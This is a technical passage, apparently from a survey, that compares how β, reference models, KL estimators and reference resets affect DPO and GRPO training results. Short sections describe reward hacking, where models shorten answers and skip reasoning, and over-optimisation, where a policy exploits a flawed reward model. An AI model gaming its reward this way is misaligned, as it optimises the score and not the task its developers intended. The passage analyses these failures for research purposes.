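DPO doesn't require the reference to be the model where training starts. Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models and replaced the reference with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40:

| Model in training | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
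|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tulu-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

With the Mistral reference, Mistral-7B scored 4 points above its best result with itself as the reference. The far stronger Llama reference did not help it at any β. Tulu-2-7B gained 0.7 points with the Llama reference, which is within the noise, and never regained its starting score of 8.50 with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu-2-7B is built on an earlier Llama. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is four pairings, only one of which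 produced a large gain.

In the two pairings that helped, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the model served as its own reference. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point when the reference is the starting checkpoint, but pulls the policy toward the reference when the reference is a better model. At β = 10, a modelled preference of 95% takes a margin of only 0.29 nats, so a pair contributes little once the policy separates the two responses slightly more strongly than the reference does. With a large β and a better model as reference, training therefore resembles distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's probabilities. That would explain why the best Mistral-7B run finished so close to its reference's own score. This kind of gain draws on information from a second model, which a run with the usual reference doesn't have.

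### A reference trained on the same data

A DPO-trained model can also serve as a stronger reference. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the original SFT model. The best result was 16.75, again at β = 1. The improvement is too small to mean much, but Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a method in *Pre-DPO* and tested it more widely.

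Pre-DPO trains twice on the same pairs. The first run uses either DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a related loss that has no reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a fixed target margin. The second run starts from the original checkpoint and uses ordinary DPO, with the model from the first run as a fixed "guiding" reference. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the best β for each DPO run in brackets. "Base" models first went through SFT.

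| Starting model | Before | DPO, usual reference | DPO, reference from DPO | SimPO alone | DPO, reference from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 6.1 | 10.5 (0.005) | 12.5 (0.05) | 13.1 | 18.1 (0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 (0.05) | 39.3 (0.05) | 33.8 | 35.0 (0.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 18.6 | 24.8 (0.005) | 27.4 (0.2) | 34.7 | 37.2 (0.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 (0.01) | 53.3 (0.05) | 51.7 | 54.6 (0.1) |

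To tune DPO, Pan and colleagues first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1, then tried four more learning rates with each of the two best values. That makes 15 runs for one DPO result. The best β was larger with the guiding reference in seven of the eight cases and the same in the eighth.

The biggest change in the table is for Qwen2.5-7B Base, where DPO scores 24.8 with the usual reference and 37.2 with the SimPO-trained one, using the same loss, preference pairs and starting model. SimPO alone scores 34.7, so most of that advantage was already in the reference. On Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, DPO scores slightly lower with the SimPO-trained reference than with the usual one.

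Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to how DPO weights its training pairs. With the usual reference, every pair starts with the same weight. If the guiding model is the reference instead, and it has moved 20 nats toward the preferred response on one pair and 20 nats toward the rejected response on another, the sigmoid factors in their weights start at 0.73 and 0.27 when β = 0.05. Pairs that the first run learned easily therefore count for more from the first step, and pairs that conflicted with the rest count for less.

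If the first run reached its optimum, the guiding model would be the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β₁), according to the formula for the optimal policy. A second run reweights that by exp(r/β₂), so the two runs together are equivalent to a single run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For Qwen2.5-7B Base with a DPO-trained guiding model, 1/0.005 + 1/0.2 = 205, which gives β ≈ 0.0049. The second run's optimum is therefore almost the same as that of the first, where β was 0.005. Any real gain has to come from the path that training takes, which fits the explanation from weights.

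The size of the real gain is less certain. Two epochs of ordinary DPO, which take as much compute as Pre-DPO, scored 11.0 on Llama-3.2-3B Base and 35.2 on the Instruct version, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3, so extra training alone doesn't account for the difference. But Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback randomly in half and trained a 3B Qwen model on each half. With ordinary DPO, the two models scored 11.6 and 13.9. These runs differed only in which random half they used, yet the 2.3-point gap between them is about as large as Pre-DPO's average gain of 2.5. With a guiding reference trained on the same half, the scores rose to 13.9 and 14.1, so only the weaker run improved noticeably.

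### Peak accuracy and stability

On mathematics, the best β depends partly on whether runs are judged by their highest score during training or their final score. *Harnessing Negative Signals* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution from a stronger teacher. The first three runs below used learning rates chosen to make the initial updates about equal in size. The last two are the best runs from separate learning-rate sweeps.

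| β | Learning rate | Peak on Math500 | How the run was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | matched first update; later collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | matched first update; stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | matched first update; stable |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.3% | best learning rate |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.2% | best learning rate |

In the collapsed run, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions dropped sharply, and accuracy fell with them. The paper offers only modest evidence for its claim that a higher β limits peak accuracy. The run at β = 0.1 used a very small, untuned learning rate, so it may have trained too little. The two tuned runs, whose β values differ tenfold, peaked 1.1 points apart. These peaks are averages of four samples per problem. In the paper's final evaluation, which used 16 samples and different software, the configuration that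 had peaked at 82.3% scored 81.3%, a drop almost as large as the gap between the tuned runs.

A very small β can also be the wrong choice. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) built its preference pairs by having the model judge its own answers, so the labels are noisy. DPO solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt at β = 0.1 and 13.56% in its best configuration, at β = 5, which still fell short of plain SFT. The best run may also have used a different learning rate and number of epochs, so the 8.5-point gain may not be due to β alone. Still, a strong constraint makes sense when many labels are wrong, because keeping the margins small limits how much the policy learns from each mistake.

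### Giving the reference its own weight

β has two jobs in DPO, since it multiplies both the policy's log-ratio and the reference's. The machine-learning researcher Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, separates them. With log-ratios taken between the preferred and rejected responses, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x) ] − γ log [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Ordinary DPO is the case γ = β. Cho objects to it by considering two reference models that rank all responses identically, though one is more confident. If only the ranking matters, both should lead to about the same policy, but they don't when γ is tied to β. A separate γ can cancel the difference in confidence because the optimal policy, derived as before, contains π_ref raised to the power γ/β. Setting γ below β flattens the reference, and setting it above β sharpens it.

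Cho works through the consequences with a hinge loss, which is zero once the policy's log-ratio reaches γ/β times the reference's. Suppose the reference makes the preferred response ten times less likely than the rejected one, a log-ratio of −2.3. At γ = β, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference already has zero loss, although it ranks the pair wrongly. At γ = 0, its log-ratio has to rise by 2.3 nats, which makes the two responses equally likely. At γ = 2β, the threshold is −4.6, so the pair contributes nothing to the loss. If the reference already ranks a pair correctly, a large γ makes training widen the gap further.

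The hinge loss makes ordinary DPO appear to learn less than it does. At the start of training, the original loss is log 2 on every pair, not very close to zero as Cho writes, and all pairs contribute equally. The asymmetry Cho describes appears in the original loss when γ differs from β. For example, with β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and reference log-ratios of 20 and −20 nats, the sigmoid factor starts at 0.88 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.12 for the other. Setting γ = 0 swaps these two values.

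Cho reports no experiments, but Liu and colleagues trained a model without a reference, which is equivalent to using this loss at γ = 0. That model did worse than one trained with ordinary DPO and wrote very long answers. SimPO also drops the reference but often does better than DPO, as on the two base models above, so its length normalization or fixed margin seems to matter. The natural test of Cho's argument would be to try intermediate values of γ.

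### Changing β from batch to batch or pair to pair

β can also vary within a run. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that the best value depends on how informative a pair is, and adjusts β for each batch while also filtering out outliers. On the first of the paper's four data mixtures, a fixed β scored 50.17 and the per-batch version 57.68. On the last, the scores were 29.15 and 34.92. Adjusting β separately for every pair did worse than keeping it fixed, scoring 49.18 on the first mixture and 16.82 on the last. The paper attributes this to outlying pairs receiving extreme values of β.

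In *SP2DPO*, He and colleagues avoid extremes by setting each pair's β before training, between 0.03 and 0.3. In the full version, three language models rate how large and how certain the difference between the two responses is, and a larger, more certain difference gives a larger β. A pair about riding a turkey vulture, where one response warns against it and the other suggests where to go, gets a β of about 0.26, while a pair of nearly identical refusals to display a picture of a dog gets about 0.06.

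Giving important pairs a larger β is meant to strengthen their updates. It does at the first step, but it also makes those pairs saturate at a smaller margin.

The results on AlpacaEval 2 were close to those of a fixed β chosen for each model:

| Model | Before DPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | Random β per pair | Rated β per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 7.45 | 5.14 | 5.43 | 6.02 | 6.82 |
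| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 40.59 | 41.08 | 40.58 | 39.35 | 41.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 34.80 | 34.46 | 33.55 | 32.02 | 34.19 |

The rated schedule beat random values on all three models, so the ratings carry information, but it didn't beat the best fixed β on any of them. Its main benefit is that developers can skip the sweep, though they need other models to annotate about 60,000 pairs. On a fourth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the score rose from 13.7 before training to between 31.1 and 32.6 with the three fixed values, so running DPO at all mattered far more than which of those values was used.

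Other narrow sweeps of β have also shown little effect. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the rate of confident hallucinations from 7.64% to 7.16%. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) selected β = 0.05 for writing nursing notes because perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was 13.98 at that value, compared with 14.20 and 14.12 at the neighboring values. The spread around each of those averages was almost 3, so the data hardly support choosing one value over the others.

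### Is any default defensible?

The best β in these experiments ranges from 0.001 to 5:

| Experiment | Values of β tried | Best β | Range of scores across β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, translation | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 (COMET) |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Tulu-2-7B | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.6, plus one collapse |
| He and colleagues, four models | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
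| *Harnessing Negative Signals*, tuned learning rates | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| *Learning from Saturated Data* | 0.1 to 5 | 5 | 8.5, other settings may differ |

Differences between methods are often no larger than the effects of β and the reference model. After tuning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* found only 1.1 points between the best and worst of four losses on its average over five benchmarks. Pre-DPO's average gain was 2.5 points. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DPO ranked above or below ORPO, a competing loss without a reference model, depending only on β. A gap of one or two points between DPO and another method is therefore weak evidence that either is better if the DPO run used one β without testing others. A gap of ten points, such as SimPO's lead over a well-tuned DPO on Qwen2.5-7B Base, is much harder to attribute to β.

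The usual default of β = 0.1 is a reasonable first value to try for a chat model with fairly clean preference labels and the starting checkpoint as the reference. In those experiments it usually improved the model and never destroyed it, and it was the best of three values for two of He and colleagues' models. But it is a poor choice for the DPO baseline in a comparison. Mistral-7B scored 2.2 points lower with it, and the translation model became worse than before training on two of three metrics. In online DPO too, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a much higher peak rating at β = 0.002 than at 0.1.

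No other single value of β would be a better universal default, because 0.01 was the best setting for Mistral-7B but harmful for Tulu-2-7B. Developers of new models do sweep β. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, documents separate sweeps of β, learning rate and batch size for offline DPO. For a chat model that serves as its own reference, the evidence favors testing β values from about 0.005 to 0.5 at more than one learning rate. With noisy labels or a stronger reference, the range has to extend to 1 or beyond.

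## What changes when GRPO runs without a KL penalty?

GRPO can train without a KL penalty (β = 0), whereas DPO learns nothing at that setting, and many GRPO runs since 2025 have omitted the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known recipe of this kind, used to train the Qwen2.5-32B base model on competition mathematics. The model reached 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult US school competition, compared with 30% for the paper's first GRPO run.

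Yu and colleagues drop the KL penalty because they consider it unnecessary, but they report no experiment on removing it. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to change a model's behavior without letting it diverge far from the initial model, while a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to diverge much further.

Removing the penalty also saves memory, because the reference model no longer needs to be loaded. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, that frees about 16 gigabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty for this reason. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same motive to the DAPO team (Yu and colleagues), but the DAPO paper gives only the argument about distance.

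### What else DAPO changed

DAPO makes four other changes to GRPO:

- **Asymmetric clipping.** The upper limit on the ratio ρ rises from 1.2 to 1.28, while the lower limit stays at 0.8. Under the old limit, a token with probability 0.01 could gain from an increase only up to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 was effectively unrestricted. Yu and colleagues had seen the policy become nearly deterministic early in training, and they wanted to give unlikely tokens more room to grow.
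- **Token-level loss.** The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. DAPO weights all tokens in the group equally.
- **Dynamic sampling.** DAPO discards prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.
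- **Handling of overlong answers.** Answers cut off at the length limit used to receive the reward for a wrong answer, even if the reasoning was sound. DAPO first excluded them from the loss, then added a length penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

Yu and colleagues added these changes one after another and measured the result on AIME 2024:

| Run | AIME 2024 | Gain over the previous row |
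|---|---|---|
| Naive GRPO | 30 | |
| + excluding cut-off answers | 36 | 6 |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

The table has no row for removing the KL penalty. The listed steps account for the whole gain from 30 to 50, so either the naive run already lacked the penalty or Yu and colleagues removed it along with one of the listed changes. They don't state which. The steps are also cumulative, so dynamic sampling added its 8 points to a run that already had all the other changes. It might have added more or less by itself.

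*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Dynamic sampling made each training step over 25% slower and did not improve accuracy. The best model used DAPO without dynamic sampling and scored 53.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. This 2.5-point lead also can't be attributed to any single change, because clipping, loss averaging and the KL penalty all differed between the two runs.

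Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal, also interacts with the KL penalty. The penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference on those prompts, so discarding the groups removes some regularization. Without the penalty, these groups contribute nothing to the update, and discarding them only makes room for more useful ones.

A run called DAPO may include only some of these changes. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on understanding micro-dramas, calls its algorithm DAPO but leaves out dynamic sampling. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, lists the parts of DAPO it adopts: dynamic sampling, the token-level loss and the removal of the KL penalty.

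If a DAPO-style run beats offline DPO by five points, the gain can't be credited to the loss, the fresh data or the missing KL penalty alone. The reward may also differ, since DAPO penalizes length. In the table above, the two steps that deal with overlong answers together add 9 points.

### What happens when only β changes

Lian also varied β in GRPO and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. Accuracy on Countdown was highest at β = 0.0075 and 0.01. Smaller values did not improve it, and β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, made the model significantly worse. As β fell, the policy moved further from the reference and the gradients grew, which Lian links to less stable updates.

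The answers also got shorter at small β, and some reached a result with little or no reasoning. Lian calls this reward hacking and attributes it to how GRPO averages its loss. A correct short answer spreads its advantage over fewer tokens, so each token gets a larger update. The token-level loss and a larger reward for the required format each reduced the problem. A KL penalty can hide this flaw in the loss, so removing the penalty from plain GRPO may do more harm than removing it from DAPO.

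The effect of removing the KL penalty also depends on group size. In Lian's DAPO runs with only two responses per prompt, the model performed poorly without a KL penalty and moved far from its starting point. With two samples, the group average is a very noisy baseline, and a penalty limits the damage from misleading updates.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems, using larger values of β, between 0.05 and 1, and the starting model as reference. In the configurations that trained stably, accuracy rose as β fell. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, a run with no penalty beat all the runs at β = 0.1. But 0.1 is ten times the best value in Lian's sweep, so this result doesn't show that zero is better than 0.01.

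The most dramatic failure at β = 0 comes from Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*. The models were small two-layer transformers that had to reverse a sequence of binary tokens, and they got a reward only if the entire output was correct. The table gives the share of sequences with any mistake after training:

| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
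| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

The penalty in Kaddour's runs measures divergence from the rollout policy, π_old, rather than from a fixed reference model. It drops to zero every time the rollout policy is refreshed, so, like clipping, it can't keep the policy near its starting point. Keeping it there would be undesirable anyway, because the initial network guessed at random.

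Kaddour's explanation depends on correct answers being rare. At length 7, a random guess is right once in 128 attempts, so only about 6% of groups of eight contain a correct answer at first. The few informative groups changed the shared weights, which also changed the policy on every other prompt. GRPO made several passes over each batch in these runs, and on later passes the KL penalty pulled the policy back on those other prompts. In a related experiment with groups of 32, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7% when Kaddour excluded all groups with equal rewards from the loss.

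With one pass over each batch, GRPO's error in that setting was 4.3%. If a pass is a single update, as Kaddour's description suggests, the penalty had no effect in that run because the policy and its snapshot were still identical. So the penalty may be needed mainly when batches are reused, but the pattern isn't simple, since two passes gave an error of 37.6% even with the penalty. These results are a reason for caution when rewards are sparse and updates are repeated, but they are weak evidence about whether a pretrained language model needs to stay near its reference.

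### Why equal β can give different gradients

Two GRPO runs with the same β and reference model can still be regularized differently, because there are two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. The estimate k in the original GRPO loss is called k3, and the alternative, k1, is log(π_θ/π_ref). Both are correct on average, but k3 varies much less, which is why many developers prefer it. In the two-answer example, where the reference gives the better answer a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.65, k1 is 1.18 for the better answer and −0.82 for the worse one, while k3 is close to 0.47 for both.

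The code can also either subtract the estimate from the reward, as early reinforcement learning from human feedback did, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. The choice affects the gradient because the weights θ change both the estimate for each response and which responses the policy generates. The correct gradient of the average penalty includes both effects. A penalty in the loss captures only the first, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step, while a penalty in the reward captures only the second, because the code treats rewards as constants.

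We can calculate the pull toward the reference exactly for the two-answer example. The numbers below are gradients with respect to the log-odds of the better answer, at β = 1. Positive values move the policy back toward the reference. The last column describes what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained the 7B and 8B models on mathematics.

| Estimator and placement | Pull when the policy is at 0.65 | Pull when the policy is at 0.95 | Training |
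|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.46 | 0.21 | stable |
| k3 in the loss (original GRPO) | 0.45 | 0.75 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.01 | −0.54 | partial or complete collapse |

Only k1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL divergence. The original GRPO form gives the gradient of the swapped divergence mentioned earlier, which is about as large as the true gradient at 0.65 but more than three times as large at 0.95.

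When the k1 estimator of the KL penalty is in the loss, the contributions of different responses cancel on average, so β has no systematic effect and the penalty only adds noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the stable runs with this configuration performed about as well as runs with no penalty.

The last row has the wrong sign at 0.95. By then the policy has made the worse answer 16 times less likely than under the reference, and k3 for that answer is 12.2. Subtracting 12.2 from its reward trains the policy to produce that answer even less often, which moves the policy further from the reference. Shah and colleagues found that this configuration failed at every β they tried.

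Of the two stable forms, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05 with Qwen2.5-7B, its scores were 6.2% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. They also applied each estimator in the reward and the loss at once, which restores the correct gradient, and both runs beat k3 in the loss alone.

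Weaker regularization may also partly explain why k1 did better. Lower β helped both stable forms, and equal β doesn't mean equal regularization. In the example, k3 in the loss pulls much harder once the policy has moved far from the reference. Shah and colleagues found that the policy trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference on one measure, the forward KL divergence, although they don't think this directly explains the difference in scores. Comparing the forms at their own best β would help to separate the two explanations.

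Their mathematics runs used a simpler algorithm than GRPO. It compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which creates another difference between putting the penalty in the reward and putting it in the loss. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, it divides both by the same number. If the penalty is in the loss, the code divides only the reward, so the effective β changes from prompt to prompt, as described earlier.

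Lanchantin and colleagues used β = 0.001 in their GRPO run. At that value, either stable form of the KL penalty probably has little effect compared with advantages that are often near 1. At 0.04 or 0.1, the choice between them could well matter. Open-source training libraries such as verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL have separate settings for the KL estimator and where it is applied, so a paper that reports only β doesn't fully specify the regularization.

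### What a KL penalty can fail to protect

The divergence in GRPO's objective, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), is often called the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy writes things that the reference model rarely would. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it is large when the policy has stopped writing things that the reference often would.

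Suppose the reference model solves a problem in ten ways, each with probability 0.1, and training makes the policy prefer one of them:

| Policy's probability for each of the other nine ways | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.23 | 3.9 |
| 0.000001 | 2.30 | 10.1 |

If the reference model gives ten responses equal probability, the reverse KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.30, even if the policy produces only one of them. Once the policy has cut the other nine to one in a thousand, dropping them entirely adds almost nothing to the KL.

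In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the standard penalty a poor safeguard in long runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with different values of β, using the same checkpoint as the reference. With no penalty, the score began to fall immediately, although the training reward kept rising. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

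After 100 more steps, a higher β had reduced the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues infer that the policy had narrowed to a few solution patterns that worked on the training problems, while staying within what the reference might produce. Their method adds one correct response from the reference model to every group, so the policy keeps training on older solutions. It can also reset the reference periodically.

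This experiment is the closest thing to the row missing from DAPO's ablation, since it varies the penalty within a DAPO run. But it covers only the period after the peak, and its reference model was already well trained. When Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference, performance fell rapidly. So a penalty of reasonable strength can still fail because it pulls toward a weak model.

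Their explanation fits the objective better than it fits the gradient. The main runs used k3 in the loss, and as Shah and colleagues show, the gradient of that estimator is the forward KL's gradient at each token, which should in principle discourage the policy from dropping tokens to which the reference gives high probability. But the policy still generates the text leading up to each token. If it has stopped producing the opening of a solution, it never reaches the later steps, and the penalty can't restore them. A rare opening gets a strong correction when it is sampled, but with groups of ordinary size that may not happen for a long time. The results were similar with another estimator, whose gradient does follow the reverse KL, so the direction of the KL may matter less than the fact that all the samples come from the policy.

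Preserving the reference model's range of answers also may not improve scores. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, using k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower than using k1 in the reward, but produced a weaker model. Those runs lasted 250 steps and didn't reach the late decline that Huang and colleagues studied, so the two findings may describe different stages of training.

### What still limits drift at β = 0

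Even without a KL penalty, other parts of GRPO still slow the policy down.

Clipping is active in DAPO, which makes 16 updates on each batch, but it only slows the drift. If a token's probability ratio reached the upper clipping limit on every batch, its probability would rise from 1% to nearly 100% in about 26 batches with a limit of 1.2, and in about 19 with a limit of 1.28. Lian adds that clipping is not a hard limit even within a batch. Once a ratio passes the limit, clipping doesn't bring it back, and updates for other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the same weights.

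A low learning rate and a short run also keep the policy near its starting point. Both DAPO and the runs by Shah and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In Lian's experiments with PPO, a higher rate raised accuracy faster, but the policy became deterministic sooner and its accuracy fluctuated more. Two GRPO runs at β = 0 can therefore move quite different distances from the same starting model.

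The training signal also weakens as the model improves, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update. With groups of 16, about 56% contain both right and wrong answers at a 95% success rate, but only 15% do at 99%. Dynamic sampling removes much of this implicit limit by replacing the uninformative groups with ones from prompts that the model still sometimes gets wrong. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, so it weakens this limit as well as dropping the explicit KL penalty.

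Fresh samples also help keep training stable without a penalty. An update on the policy's own responses mostly shifts probability among responses it already produces, and if the update leads to bad answers, they appear in the next batch and get low rewards. When the responses are stale, this correction arrives late. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of stale responses with asynchronous training, in which one copy of the model generates responses while another trains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown at lag settings of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 kept it stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at a lag of 10.

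When online GRPO works at β = 0, fresh data may have made the KL penalty unnecessary. The same setting could fail with older responses, so the result doesn't show that regularization is unimportant in general.

### Verifiable rewards and learned reward models

Yu and colleagues restrict their argument against the KL penalty to long reasoning, and they score answers with a rule that checks the final result against the correct one. The case for a penalty is much stronger with a learned reward model, which can give bad text a high score.

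The formula for the optimal policy shows how much β can matter when the reward model is flawed. Take the two-answer example again, with rewards of 0 and 1, and add a nonsensical response that the reference writes once in a million samples. Suppose a flawed reward model gives it a score of 3. The optimal policy writes the nonsense about 0.02% of the time at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. If a checker correctly gives this response 0, the optimal policy almost never writes it at any β. In practice, training can reinforce such a response only after the policy samples it, but a long run samples many responses, and most reward models have more than one flaw.

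This problem is called over-optimization, and it is why Shah and colleagues describe the penalty as a key ingredient of training on human preferences. Their experiments, like the others in this section, used rewards that a program can verify, so none of them supports dropping the penalty when a reward model scores the answers.

A correct checker doesn't prevent every kind of over-optimization. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward on training problems rose while AIME scores fell, and Yu and colleagues found that final training reward often correlated little with validation accuracy. The checker graded each training answer correctly, but the policy had learned patterns that didn't transfer. A KL penalty is a weak remedy, since in Huang and colleagues' experiment it only delayed the decline at ordinary values of β and prevented it only at a value that also stopped the policy from learning.

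Defenders of the penalty also argue, plausibly, that it preserves abilities that the training doesn't exercise. Shah and colleagues found little sign of this on the science questions, where a higher β lowered scores as it did on mathematics. But these multiple-choice questions are fairly close to the reasoning that the models were trained on, so the result doesn't rule out that removing the penalty harms abilities such as dialogue or writing.

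For mathematics with a reliable checker, fresh samples and groups of eight or more, β = 0 is a reasonable setting. The evidence against values of 0.04 and above is stronger than the evidence against values around 0.01. With stale responses or very small groups, a small penalty is worth the extra memory it requires. If the reward comes from a learned model, a GRPO run at β = 0 represents the method poorly, and a comparison with DPO should include GRPO runs at several positive values of β.

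## What changes when the reference model is reset during training?

A KL penalty can hold a policy back if the reference model stays the same for a whole run. In the *ARMOR* experiments, performance fell rapidly when a well-trained policy had the original base model as its reference. A reference reset avoids this by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy. The KL divergence then drops to zero, and the policy can keep changing from its current state.

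The effect of a reset is hard to isolate in most published results because something else changes at the same time. Iterative DPO is the most common case. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a judge or reward model sorts them into preference pairs, and the policy trains on those pairs, using a copy of itself from the end of the previous round as the reference. If the second round improves the model, the cause could be the fresh responses or the new reference.

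### Fresh responses and a new reference are separate choices

Developers can regenerate the responses without changing the reference model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that online DPO and online IPO draw response pairs from the current policy but keep the starting model as the reference in their log-ratios. They contrast this with an on-policy version of REBEL, a loss that fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. In that version, the latest policy supplies both the responses and the reference.

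The algorithms behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models also reset the reference, although they have no explicit KL penalty. Their loss on a response is roughly

( β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − ( r(x, y) − average reward ) )²

As in DPO, the constraint comes from the reference model in the log-ratio. Two related methods, SPO and A\*-PO, keep the starting model as the reference.

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO; Gorbatovski et al., 2025) trains on a fixed dataset but updates the reference model during training. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes two versions of this method. A soft update mixes the reference with the current policy, and a hard update replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. sDPO splits a preference dataset into parts and resets the reference between them.

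| | Reference stays fixed | Reference follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses collected once | DPO, IPO | TR-DPO, sDPO |
| Responses regenerated during training | online DPO, online IPO, SPO, A\*-PO | iterative DPO, on-policy REBEL, Kimi K1.5 and K2 |

A method's name doesn't always determine which cell it belongs in. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO belongs in the bottom-right cell because they updated its reference model along with the generator. GRPO with a KL penalty can belong in either bottom cell, because *DeepSeekMath*'s algorithm resets the reference model but many later implementations keep the starting model as the reference throughout.

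### Why k rounds at β resemble one round at β/k

The calculation that combined Pre-DPO's two runs into one extends to any number of rounds. Call the starting model π_0, and suppose that every round uses the same reward and the same β and reaches its optimum. The exponents add up, so after k rounds the policy is

π_k(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

One round at β/k has exactly the same optimum. In the two-answer example, where the starting model gives the better answer a probability of 0.2, repeated rounds at β = 1 lead to:

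| Rounds at β = 1 | Probability of the better answer | β of the equivalent single round | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 1.61 |

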